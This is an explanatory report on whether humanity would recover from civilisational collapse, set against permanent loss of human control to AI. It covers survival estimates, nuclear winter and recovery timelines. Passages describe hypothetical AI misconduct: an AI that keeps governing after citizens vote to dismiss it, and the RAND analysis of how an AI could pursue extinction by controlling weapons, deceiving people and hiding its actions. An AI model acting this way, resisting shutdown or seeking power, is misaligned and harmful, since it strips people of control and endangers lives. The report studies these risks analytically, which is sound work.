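# Recovering from the Collapse of Civilisation and Losing Human Control to AI: Which Loss Would Be Permanent?

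## What collapse, recovery and loss of human agency mean

The study of existential risk concerns events that could ruin humanity's whole future, beyond the harm they do to the people who live through them. This report is about which of two very different events of this kind would be the permanent loss. In the first, a war or a plague brings down civilisation across most of the world. Billions of people may die, but the survivors still have land, ruins and perhaps libraries, and after some centuries their descendants may live much as people do now. In the second, AI systems come to run the world and people can no longer take back control. This could happen without any deaths, and it might never end.

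Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. The usual fear is that AGI will arrive before anyone has solved alignment, though people could also lose control gradually through ordinary delegation to AI systems.

### Which disasters count as existential

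The standard definition comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted these "terminal" outcomes with "endurable" ones, which can be monstrous but still allow recovery. One of his examples of an endurable disaster was a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years.

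In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) divided existential risks into classes, two of which matter here besides extinction. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that any civilisation could attain. This class includes a collapse without recovery and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. In "flawed realization", humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of the value it could have achieved and that nobody can feasibly put right. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) uses a simpler division into extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

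A collapse falls within these classes if people never recover from it, but not if they eventually do, however long the dark age lasts. Bostrom classes permanent rule by an AI with the wrong goals as a flawed realization, and Ord classes it as a dystopia if the resulting world is bad enough.

That proviso makes the AI case harder to classify. As Bostrom points out, extinction and stagnation are descriptive terms, but calling a future flawed requires a value judgement. Two people might agree on every fact about an AI-run world where humans live long, comfortable lives but decide nothing important, and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened. They could not disagree in that way about whether a planet of foragers had failed to rebuild, because the facts would settle it.

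Both philosophers also use "humanity" more broadly than most readers would expect. Bostrom uses it to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth. Ord's chapter on the concept extends it to any new moral agents that people may create. If AI systems turned out to be such agents, a future they controlled would not necessarily be a loss for "humanity" in this sense, even if human beings had no say in it.

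In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe *ex post*, by how things actually turn out, or *ex ante*, by how far humanity's prospects fall at the time. Suppose a collapse leaves the survivors an even chance of rebuilding. On an *ex ante* definition framed in expected value, the collapse itself destroys roughly half the expected value of the future, which may be enough to count as an existential catastrophe. On the *ex post* definition, nobody can yet tell whether it was one, and perhaps nobody will be able to for thousands of years. A claim that a loss is permanent is also about how things actually turn out, so it is hard to establish in advance.

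### Why recovery carries so much weight

The case for caring so much about this line goes back to a 1984 thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom reproduces. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing everyone could cut off nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

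Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length are possible, all of which the total war would prevent. The last 1% of today's population is about 80 million people. Their deaths would be terrible in themselves, but by this count nearly all of the loss would be the future lives that depended on their survival.

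Parfit's argument assumes, without saying so, that the survivors of the 99% war recover. Ord makes this explicit when he retells the story, with survivors who endure centuries of darkness and then rebuild civilisation to its old height. Suppose instead that they recover with probability *r*, and that a world which never recovers is worth very little compared with one which does. The expected loss from the 99% war is then about (1 − *r*) × 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Even if *r* is 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, that is 10<sup>15</sup> lives, more than a hundred thousand times as many as the war itself would kill. The lower *r* is, the closer the expected loss comes to that of a war that kills everyone.

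We can apply the same calculation to a bloodless disaster by adding to Parfit's list a peaceful handover of the world to AI that nobody can ever reverse. The chance of recovery is zero by stipulation, so the size of the loss depends entirely on how good the future under AI would be, which the calculation does not estimate.

The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a person lives or whether that person exists yet. Bostrom presents this as a simplification, and some philosophers deny that people who might never be born give anyone a reason to act. Ord replies that all but the least plausible of their views still favour protecting future generations from an unrecoverable collapse, presumably because real people would be living after it. Collapse and loss of control both leave people alive, so in either case someone who cares nothing for merely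 possible people can still care how the people who do exist would live.

### What collapse is, and what can recover

Civilisational collapse means that the systems supplying food, water, power and government fail across most of the world for long enough to stop industrial production. Ord defines it more narrowly, as the loss of civilisation everywhere, at least for a time, with people back in a pre-agricultural way of life and without writing, cities or law. This is partly why he can say that no collapse has ever happened, even on the scale of one continent. A world that lost its power grids and governments but kept its farms and village schools would have collapsed under the first definition but not under Ord's, so we can learn little about one kind of collapse from an estimate made for the other.

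Technology could bring about a collapse in several ways, most of them already on Bostrom's list of 2002:

- Nuclear war could destroy cities and then, through smoke in the upper atmosphere, ruin harvests far from any target.
- An engineered pathogen, released on purpose or by accident, could remove the workers who keep food, water and power moving.
- Extreme climate change could weaken states and food supplies, though Ord told Andy Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, that he sees it chiefly as a strain that worsens other dangers.
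- Self-replicating nanomachines, which remain hypothetical, could consume or poison the living environment.
- AI could cause many essential services to fail at once, through attack or through a fault in software that they all share.

Because AI is on this list, the two disasters can overlap. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI disasters might unfold, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that a society could recover from a collapse and still end up permanently disempowered. They also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it can be reversed. A collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable, so a failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery will never come. Bostrom (2013) likewise argued that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why civilisation would not rebuild, since one would expect even a totally collapsed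 civilisation to do so eventually.

"Recovery" can refer to population, to technology, or to institutions and values, and these need not return together. Around 1800 the world had roughly a billion people and very little industry, so the descendants of a few survivors could repopulate the continents without electric motors. Technology can return without liberty. The Soviet Union under Stalin built steelworks and power stations very quickly while the state ruled by terror, and a rebuilt world could in principle have chip factories and hospitals under a single global tyranny. A farming community might also keep courts, elections and a belief in equal rights for generations after its last engine stopped working. Institutions can even survive a huge loss of population. By Ord's figures, the Black Death killed between a fifth and a half of Europe's people, and civilisation there survived.

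Most writers who ask whether humanity would recover mean whether it would regain roughly today's level of technology. Whether institutions and values would recover is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki define recovery more loosely, so that a recovered civilisation need not reproduce today's machines or institutions as long as it has the capacity for a viable human future. They set no numerical threshold for that capacity.

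*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to sorting disasters this way. It criticises Bostrom for classing world wars, mass enslavement and epidemics as disasters humanity can endure, and for calling them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already been through the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others now dread. Bostrom's phrasing does seem callous, but that is a weaker objection to the distinction between temporary and permanent losses, and Bostrom himself classes genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it. Still, a rebuilt world could regain every technology after whole peoples and their languages had been lost for ever, and the word "recovered" would then apply only to its technology.

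### Human agency and its permanent loss

In this debate, human agency means people's collective ability to influence where civilisation goes and to revise their earlier choices. Ord explained it to Fitch by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are clever, but their fate depends on humans, who out-think them and cooperate on a far larger scale. Humanity currently controls its own destiny in a way no other species does, and Ord wonders how it could keep that control once machines outperformed people at almost every task.

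Human agency here is collective. A single citizen has almost no influence over history and never did, so one person's powerlessness doesn't show that humanity has lost its agency. Agency also doesn't require people to supervise every decision. Sienicki and Sienicki describe it as a practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. They represent it as a number between 0 and 1, but admit that the scale is uncalibrated and doesn't specify how influence is shared among people. That last omission is serious because if a dozen people commanded an obedient AI that ruled everyone else, some humans would be in control, but almost all of humanity would have lost its say. In 2002, Bostrom counted such a world as a possible existential disaster.

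Agency also matters because a society that keeps it can correct a poor choice of goals. Bostrom argues that people may be badly wrong about what is worth wanting, so they have reason to protect their ability to recognise value and pursue it.

Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and there is not, and never will be, a realistic way to restore it. "Dependence, temporary delegation, or a finite interruption of control is insufficient," they write. They also distinguish the influence people have today from their chance of avoiding permanent loss. People under foreign occupation may have little influence now but an excellent chance of regaining it. In a country with free elections and a fully automated army, people might have plenty of influence that they are unlikely to keep. Neither case is yet permanent disempowerment. The framework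 is a way of sorting cases and isn't based on measurements, but it is strict enough to be useful.

A voter who asks an AI system how to vote and follows its advice is delegating. She can ignore the advice next time, consult another system, or listen to a neighbour who disagrees. The case becomes more troubling if nearly every voter relies on the same system for both advice and most of what they know about the candidates. The votes would still formally be theirs, but it would matter more whether enough people could notice that the advice had gone wrong and act on it.

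Suppose AI drafts a state's laws, sets its budget and runs its police, while citizens keep the right to dismiss it. They depend heavily on the AI, but they remain in charge as long as dismissal would work. That requires the AI to stand down when ordered, and trained officials or a different AI to be available to replace it. If switching it off would close the hospitals and empty the shops within a week, and nobody alive knew how to run either, citizens would have lost their agency in practice, even though the law still gave them the right to dismiss the AI.

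Finally, suppose the citizens vote to dismiss the AI and it keeps governing. They have lost their influence, even if the AI governs well and everyone is rich. But the loss is not yet permanent, because the system might break down, its operators might regain access to it, or it might hand power back after forty years. Any of these would make its rule a finite interruption, perhaps dreadful, but endurable in Bostrom's sense. Anyone who calls the loss permanent must show why every realistic way back is closed and will stay closed. Bostrom places the same burden on anyone who predicts a collapse without recovery.

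## Whether people would survive the collapse

Humanity can recover from a collapse only if enough people survive it. The most detailed argument that they would is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). Rodriguez took three disasters as given, without estimating how likely they were, and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. She counted a failure of essential systems as a collapse only if it was nearly worldwide and lasted more than six months.

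The study is a collection of rough estimates, and she presents it as a first step. She lists the hours she spent on each question, from less than one to about ten, and admits that some of her figures come from poor sources. Many of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing her answer, because so few people are needed to continue the species.

### What the survivors would eat

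In Rodriguez's first case, a pandemic kills half of the world's people, leaving 4 billion alive and roads, power lines and the climate undamaged. She doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, but assumes for the sake of argument that it does. The survivors eat what is in shops and grain stores, and she expects fighting over those supplies to cut their number to between 10 million and 100 million. After that they hunt, gather and farm without machines. Many would already know how, because by her estimate one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today. If half of those farmers died and only a tenth of the rest kept the land and tools they needed, at least 50 million people could still feed themselves.

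The second case is a nuclear war that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and darkens the sky. Temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. The 800 million people who survive the initial catastrophe eat the remaining food stores, then fish and plant hardier crops wherever anything will grow, most probably in New Zealand and Australia and possibly in South America and central Africa. The cold lasts ten years at most, after which ordinary farming can resume. She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive.

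In the third case, a war with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000. Food is less of a problem here because so few people would share the remaining supplies. Even the scarcest would last 50 years if nothing spoiled. Most would spoil long before that, but the survivors could learn to farm and fish in the meantime. A greater problem is that they might be too scattered to have children with anyone outside their own small band. Rodriguez calculates that if they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She expects most to find one within a generation, with the help of roads, signal fires and perhaps salvaged radios. She thinks droughts, storms and disease would then reduce the population to tens of thousands, but she judges extinction "fairly unlikely".

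All three cases rely on what she calls the grace period, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* for the time during which survivors can live on leftover food, fuel, medicine and tools while they learn to do without them. It lasts longer when more people have died. Her estimates of its length have varied. In the 2020 study, she estimated that the leftovers would support billions of people for several months to a year. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that food shared equally would last from a few days to a couple of weeks after a 50% population loss, and for years after a 99% loss. The shorter figure would mean far more deaths in the first case, but it hardly affects the risk of extinction, since the people most likely to survive are farmers who never relied on supermarkets.

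The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people who could keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, provided there are enough of both sexes. Even a smaller group might recover, though with more inherited disease. She points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not well above that minimum, somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. Below that level, a few bad harvests and epidemics could kill the remaining groups one after another. A disaster would have to kill between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people to leave so few.

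### The explorers who starved

The best evidence in her study against easy adaptation comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who collected cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition took more than a hundred fit, trained and well-supplied men to the Arctic, where they became stranded and slowly died because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. The Inuit knew how to find seals' breathing holes and which old sea ice had lost enough salt to drink when melted. In Australia, the Burke and Wills expedition failed in a much less harsh environment. Nardoo, one of the few food plants in the desert there, depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless the cook knows a long preparation method that is hard to guess.

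Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have books. She searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved Henrich's explorers and found nearly all of them, or close substitutes. Survivors would also have matches, knives, tarpaulins and rope, so they wouldn't need the hardest skills. Her point about information is fair, but reading about a technique is much easier than making it work while hungry, and she herself suggests that someone should test such a guide outdoors.

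Her better reply is that subsistence farmers would be at home, on land they already know how to work. That holds for a pandemic but is weaker for a nuclear winter, because knowing exactly when to plant in one valley would be less useful once the growing season there was eight degrees colder. The explorers died because their skills did not fit the place, and a sudden change of climate could cause the same problem for people who had never left their villages.

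### The calculation for 8 million survivors

Rodriguez also worked out how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose a disaster kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million, who live in *n* groups of equal size, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

The third column below shows the results. The fourth adds an illustrative 5% chance that a single cause kills every group.

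| People in each group | Number of groups | Extinction if groups fail independently | Extinction with a 5% common cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | about 1 in 10<sup>35</sup> | 5% |
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% | 48% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% | 93% |

The risk rises down the third column because the number of groups falls while each group's chance of failure stays at 99%. Rodriguez does not accept 99% for the larger groups. She argues that it would mean practically nobody out of 100,000 or a million people would find a way to eat and raise children. For a group of 100,000, she would go no higher than 80%. But the 800,000 survivors in her third case could form only eight groups of that size, and if each had an 80% chance of failure, the risk of extinction would be just under 17%. That is her upper limit for one arrangement of the survivors, but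 it is still far from negligible.

The result depends most on the assumption that the groups die out independently, which the fourth column tests by adding a chance *c* of a cause that kills every group. The total risk is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches *c* as *n* grows. With *c* at 5%, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups the survivors form.

Uncertainty about how hard survival would be has the same effect as a single event that hits every group. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that each of 800 groups has a 99% chance of dying out, and a 10% chance that the post-collapse world is so harsh that the figure is 99.99% for all of them. The average chance for a group is then 99.1%, and putting that average into the formula gives a risk of extinction of about 1 in 1,400. But the chance of extinction in the harsher world is 92%, so the correct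 total is about 9%. The simple calculation is wrong because it treats our uncertainty as independent for each group, when a harsher world would endanger all of them together.

Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between the groups' fates would make her figures too low, and she mentions the cold of a nuclear winter, disasters that cover a whole region, and the shock and distrust that all survivors might share. She still thinks independence is a reasonable assumption when people are far apart and can barely travel. She is probably right about droughts, floods and ordinary epidemics, since distance has protected humanity from them throughout its history. The remaining risk depends on causes that distance does not stop, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *c* for those.

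### Nuclear winter and the food to survive it

Nuclear winter is the most studied threat to human survival of this kind. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years. In 2022 one group combined climate, crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot and estimated how many calories each country would have after its stored food ran out. In the models, more than 5 million tonnes of soot led to mass food shortages in almost every country, and livestock and fish could not make up for the lost crops. The group estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Nearly 3 billion people could survive even the war between the United States and Russia.

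These death tolls depend on a long series of models, and scientists dispute the early ones. Another team modelled the fires in 2019 and expected less soot to form and less of it to spread. Ross (2025) describes the scientific disagreement in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* and explains that the US Congress asked for an independent assessment in 2021. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), identified major gaps in the data at every stage and recommended that modellers compare their models systematically. The uncertainty is relatively greater for the fires, their smoke and how people would respond, and it accumulates from one stage to the next. The assessment did not cover radioactive fallout.

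Besides causing famine, a nuclear winter could endanger people by changing how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) assesses the health effects using 15-year simulations of a 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan and a 150 Tg war between the United States and Russia, together with a newer 10-year simulation of the smaller war with updated chemistry. Ultraviolet light matters to the independence question because, like the cold, it could harm people on continents where no bomb had fallen.

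Still, a hazard that reaches every group might not kill every group. The effects of a nuclear winter would be very uneven, which is why island refuges have drawn interest. New Zealand is far from likely targets, and the surrounding ocean moderates its climate. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which mix of hardy crops could feed the country in scenarios ranging from no nuclear winter to a severe one. The model assumes that all trade stops, even with Australia, and leaves out the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, so it is conservative in those respects. New Zealand has about five million people. If nine in ten of them died, half a million would remain, several times the upper end of Rodriguez's range for the turning point.

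She recognises that if the only survivors were in one refuge, such as a corner of Australia or a pair of islands, they would no longer be independent groups, and an epidemic or a war among themselves could reach them all.

The other reply to the pessimists is resilient food, meaning food that people could produce without normal sunlight or farming. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a harsher case than any nuclear winter, with no new outdoor crops, no new livestock, no hunting of land animals and no harvesting of any plant material except wood. The most scalable option it identifies for the United States is to feed natural gas to edible bacteria, which companies already do, mostly to make animal feed. The country could probably build enough factories to meet its nutritional needs before its food reserves ran out, even if the disaster came without warning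 when stocks were at their lowest for the year.

That result covers only one rich country and depends on working factories, gas fields and construction firms. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs balanced diets from resilient foods for a 150 Tg winter, lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. Resilient foods could therefore do a great deal to prevent a collapse but much less to feed people after one. People without electricity could still get food from fishing, seaweed and hardy potatoes, but these would feed far fewer people.

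### If the power stays off

Estimates of how long industry could stay down, and how many people would die as a result, rest more on informed argument than on detailed modelling. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which people played the head of a company supplying power to ten cities. Some could move spare capacity between cities, which made the network more efficient and encouraged them to run it with thinner margins. In computer simulations, their networks were 35 times as likely as the other players' to fail in all ten cities at once. Real grids and supply chains share capacity in a similar way, so a shock could bring down more of them than its direct damage would suggest.

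Two readers who commented on her study disagreed about what would happen next. One thought that a plague that killed half of humanity would not stop industry at all. This reader argued that the survivors would need half as much food and could keep using the better half of the farmland, oil wells and power stations, and said that the Black Death had not reduced the food produced per survivor. The other expected frightened workers to stay at home long before half had died, and had looked into using soldiers but concluded that they could not replace the workers.

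In the second reader's version, people would suddenly need huge numbers of hand tools, hand-pumped wells and animal-drawn carts. Without fertiliser and pesticide, modern crop varieties might yield less than the old ones. If fear of infection also stopped people cooperating in groups of more than about a hundred, many would have to hunt and gather, and a starving population could wipe out the edible animals and plants.

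The second account may well be right about the terrible death toll, but it does not describe a path to extinction. A power cut kills people who depend on pumps, refrigerators and lorries, and hundreds of millions of the world's poorest farmers depend on these very little. The loss of industry adds to the risk of extinction more indirectly, by depriving survivors of vaccines, radios and factory-made food that might have helped them through a second disaster.

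Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, worries about a chain of disasters of this kind. He agrees that no single hazard is likely to kill everyone directly, but describes a scenario in which several together do. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C, and a military alliance is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool it. Nuclear war breaks out and the spraying stops. The few billion people who survive the nuclear winter then face 4.5 °C of warming within decades, along with depleted fisheries, new animal diseases and a modified smallpox virus that escaped from an abandoned laboratory.

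Kemp calls the scenario speculative and attaches no probability to it. With so many steps, it is very unlikely to happen as written. But the scenario, which ends in the place that optimists choose as a refuge, shows how survivors who would be safe from any one of the disasters could become steadily fewer and weaker as one leads to another.

### Engineered disease and mirror bacteria

Disease could more plausibly reach everyone, because survivors can carry it with them. By one estimate, the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed 90% of the Indigenous population. That is about the worst in recorded history, and people still survived. An engineered pathogen could be worse. Ord puts the chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30. Two researchers who reviewed the danger in 2017 called outright extinction from an engineered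 agent extremely unlikely, but did not rule it out. These judgements do not necessarily conflict, since Ord's category also includes a collapse without recovery, but neither rests on conclusive data. Kemp dismisses Ord's precise odds for climate change as largely baseless, and the same criticism applies to the pandemic estimate.

Isolation is the main defence against any contagious disease. A pathogen that spreads from person to person cannot reach an island that closes its ports before anyone brings the infection in. Such a pathogen also tends to die out when the people it can infect become too few and too far apart. Being scattered therefore protects survivors from a plague, although it also makes them harder to feed and organise.

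Mirror bacteria might defeat that defence. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism built from the mirror images of these molecules. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating one. They thought such bacteria would probably escape both the predators that keep natural bacteria in check and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because these depend largely on recognising molecules by their shape. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

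If that is right, closing a port might not help, because the infection could arrive in soil, water or wild animals. It would also attack the survivors' crops as well as the survivors themselves. This technology fits the idea of a common cause more closely than any other that researchers discuss. It is still hypothetical, and the scientists best placed to build such an organism have asked their colleagues not to build one.

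Future weapons could weaken the optimists' case. The reader who expected industry to survive a plague thought extinction by war was very unlikely with present arsenals, but saw most of the danger in a later war fought with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunted people down. Rodriguez's estimates are about the survivors of disasters that end, so they don't cover attacks that continue.

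### A hostile AI

RAND, the American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could deliberately cause human extinction, but not whether it would try to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining three tools that an AI might use.

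The team judged that people would probably survive somewhere even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, since the fires would make less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought an attacker could probably kill close to 100% with a pathogen, but would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable land near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

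Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed: extinction as a goal, control of the relevant weapons or factories, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after human society had stopped supporting it. He considers all this immensely difficult, but not impossible. The team gave no probability, so we cannot estimate *c* from its work. The work does suggest that the known ways to kill every person require sustained effort, and that an accident would be unlikely to do it.

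A participant in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the report, objects that killing everyone would be less difficult for an AI that already controlled the world, because it could take as long as it liked to find the last few communities. This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on scattered survivors, because people in a remote valley can wait out a plague or a darkened sky but cannot wait out an AI that keeps searching for them for centuries.

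The objection applies only if the AI has met the last of Vermeer's four conditions and can mine, manufacture and repair without human help. If it attacked before then and the power stations failed for lack of workers, the AI would stop running too, and any survivors would face roughly the conditions Rodriguez describes.

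## Whether survivors would rebuild industry, and how long it would take

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves 8 million. He puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%. In Ord's version of Parfit's story, the survivors rebuild after centuries of darkness, but the evidence for how long recovery would take is weaker than the evidence that it would happen.

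MacAskill's case rests partly on how quickly societies have recovered from enormous losses. In the century after the Black Death, European wages more than doubled, and some economic historians argue that the plague sped up later growth. Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 people before the atomic bomb, and 357,000 ten years later. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill adds that large parts of the city lay in ruins for years. The Bank of Japan paid out money there within days, and staff took customers at their word because most of its account records had burned. These recoveries are impressive, but Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and medieval Europe kept its farms, tools and governments.

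He also stresses how much survivors would inherit. They would already have maize and wheat, which early farmers took thousands of years to breed from wild grasses. They would also have abundant scrap metal and broken machines. MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. The data are clearly rough, but even the lower number of libraries would hold plenty of textbooks.

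Eight million people is also about twice the world's population in 10,000 BC, and the descendants of those 4 million people built everything that followed. MacAskill reports a good objection to this comparison from the researcher Matthew van der Merwe. A healthy six-year-old may weigh twenty kilograms, but an adult whose weight fell to twenty kilograms would die. Similarly, a population that has always been small has skills to match its size, whereas one that has just lost 99.9% of its people may depend on suppliers who no longer exist.

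### How Rodriguez reached 100 to 3,700 years

After studying survival, Rodriguez examined whether the survivors' descendants would stagnate. She assumed, pessimistically, that they would lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. Her best guess was that industrial society would return in 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years.

She first estimated how long it would take to get from farming to industry if history ran again. This has happened only once, so she assumed that a farming world has the same small chance of industrialising in any year. If the average wait is 10,000 years, nine histories in ten would industrialise between 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. Her pessimistic case assumes Britain was so lucky that only one history in ten would industrialise as early as ours did, which raises the average wait to 90,000 years.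 She expected farming to return within years if the climate was stable.

She then estimated how much faster or slower progress would be for people living among the ruins of an industrial world. Multiplying her factors gives the range of 3 to 90 that she uses.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover goods and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
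| Knowledge in surviving books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Healthier and faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these together | 2.7 to 90 times |
| All except institutions, norms and values | 0.5 to 9 times |

Her best guess is a range, with ends found by dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7. Her pessimistic range starts from 90,000 years instead. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, norms and values. She suggests that people would have got through the Middle Ages much faster if they had understood and applied the scientific method, but she calls this part of the estimate very speculative. Without it, her best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The claim that recovery would take only centuries therefore depends heavily on survivors keeping the habits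 of a scientific society, even though the estimate assumes they have forgotten how to farm.

Her ranges are also too narrow, because they are based only on the average wait and leave out chance variation around it. If the average wait were 3,700 years, the actual wait would still exceed 11,000 years about one time in twenty.

### What the odds of 97% to 99.99% measure

Rodriguez put the chance of recovering technological civilisation at between 97% and 99.99%. She got this range by comparing how long recovery would take with how long people could expect to survive before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wiped them out.

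Suppose that recovery takes *R* years on average and that natural extinction would take *E* years on average. The chance of recovery in any one year is then 1/*R* and the chance of extinction is 1/*E*. The chance that recovery comes first is

*E* / (*E* + *R*).

With *E* at 870,000 years and *R* at 3,700, this is 870,000 / 873,700, or 99.6%. The table gives the results for other recovery times and for a much higher extinction rate that Rodriguez also tried.

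| Average recovery time | Odds if natural extinction has a chance of 1 in 870,000 a year | Odds if it has a chance of 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 93% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 30% |
| 300,000 years | 74% | 4.5% |

Her published figure of 97% fits a recovery time of 30,000 years slightly better than 33,000, presumably because she rounded the speed-up to 3.

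Both extinction rates are upper limits that other researchers calculated from how long humans have already survived. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 870,000, the genus *Homo* would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting two million years, so the true risk is probably lower. If it had been 1 in 14,000, our own species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving for 200,000 years. The right-hand column is therefore an implausible worst case, at least for natural dangers.

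Natural dangers might not be the main ones. The rate leaves out leftover nuclear weapons, escaped pathogens and a climate the previous civilisation altered. It also comes from the record of a whole genus, in which every species except ours has died out. Most of those ancestors already had the skills to live where they were. A few thousand people in one refuge could be much more fragile.

The formula also leaves out stagnation, the subject of the study. It allows only recovery and extinction, so a people that survives long enough is certain to industrialise. If there is a chance *s* that some obstacle permanently blocks recovery, we must multiply the probability of recovery by (1 − *s*). An *s* of 10%, chosen only for illustration, would lower her range to between 87% and 90%. We can't estimate *s* from a record of survival, because our ancestors survived for hundreds of thousands of years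 without industrialising.

Rodriguez wrote the study between October 2019 and April 2020 and published it more than two years later as a rough draft, warning that some parts were "likely to be substantially wrong". By then she thought stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme warming could last so long. MacAskill advised her on the larger project, so we shouldn't treat his figure of 95% and her similar odds as independent estimates.

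### Five thousand years from hunting and gathering

Florian Jehn, who writes an ongoing review of research on collapse, gives a longer estimate in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024). He thinks going from hunting and gathering to a modern developed country would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He divides this path into stages and takes a typical length for each.

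Jehn allows about 2,000 years for the move to settled farming. Some of his evidence comes from Riris and colleagues (2024), who used radiocarbon dates from 16 regional studies to trace how populations rose and fell over 30,000 years. Most populations that shrank took 100 to 500 years to recover, and the slowest took about 2,000. Jehn uses these recoveries as a proxy for the growth of social organisation, but the proxy is weak because a foraging population can grow without taking up farming. His better evidence is a review of early farming in the Near East, where the change from first attempts to established agriculture took around 2,000 years.

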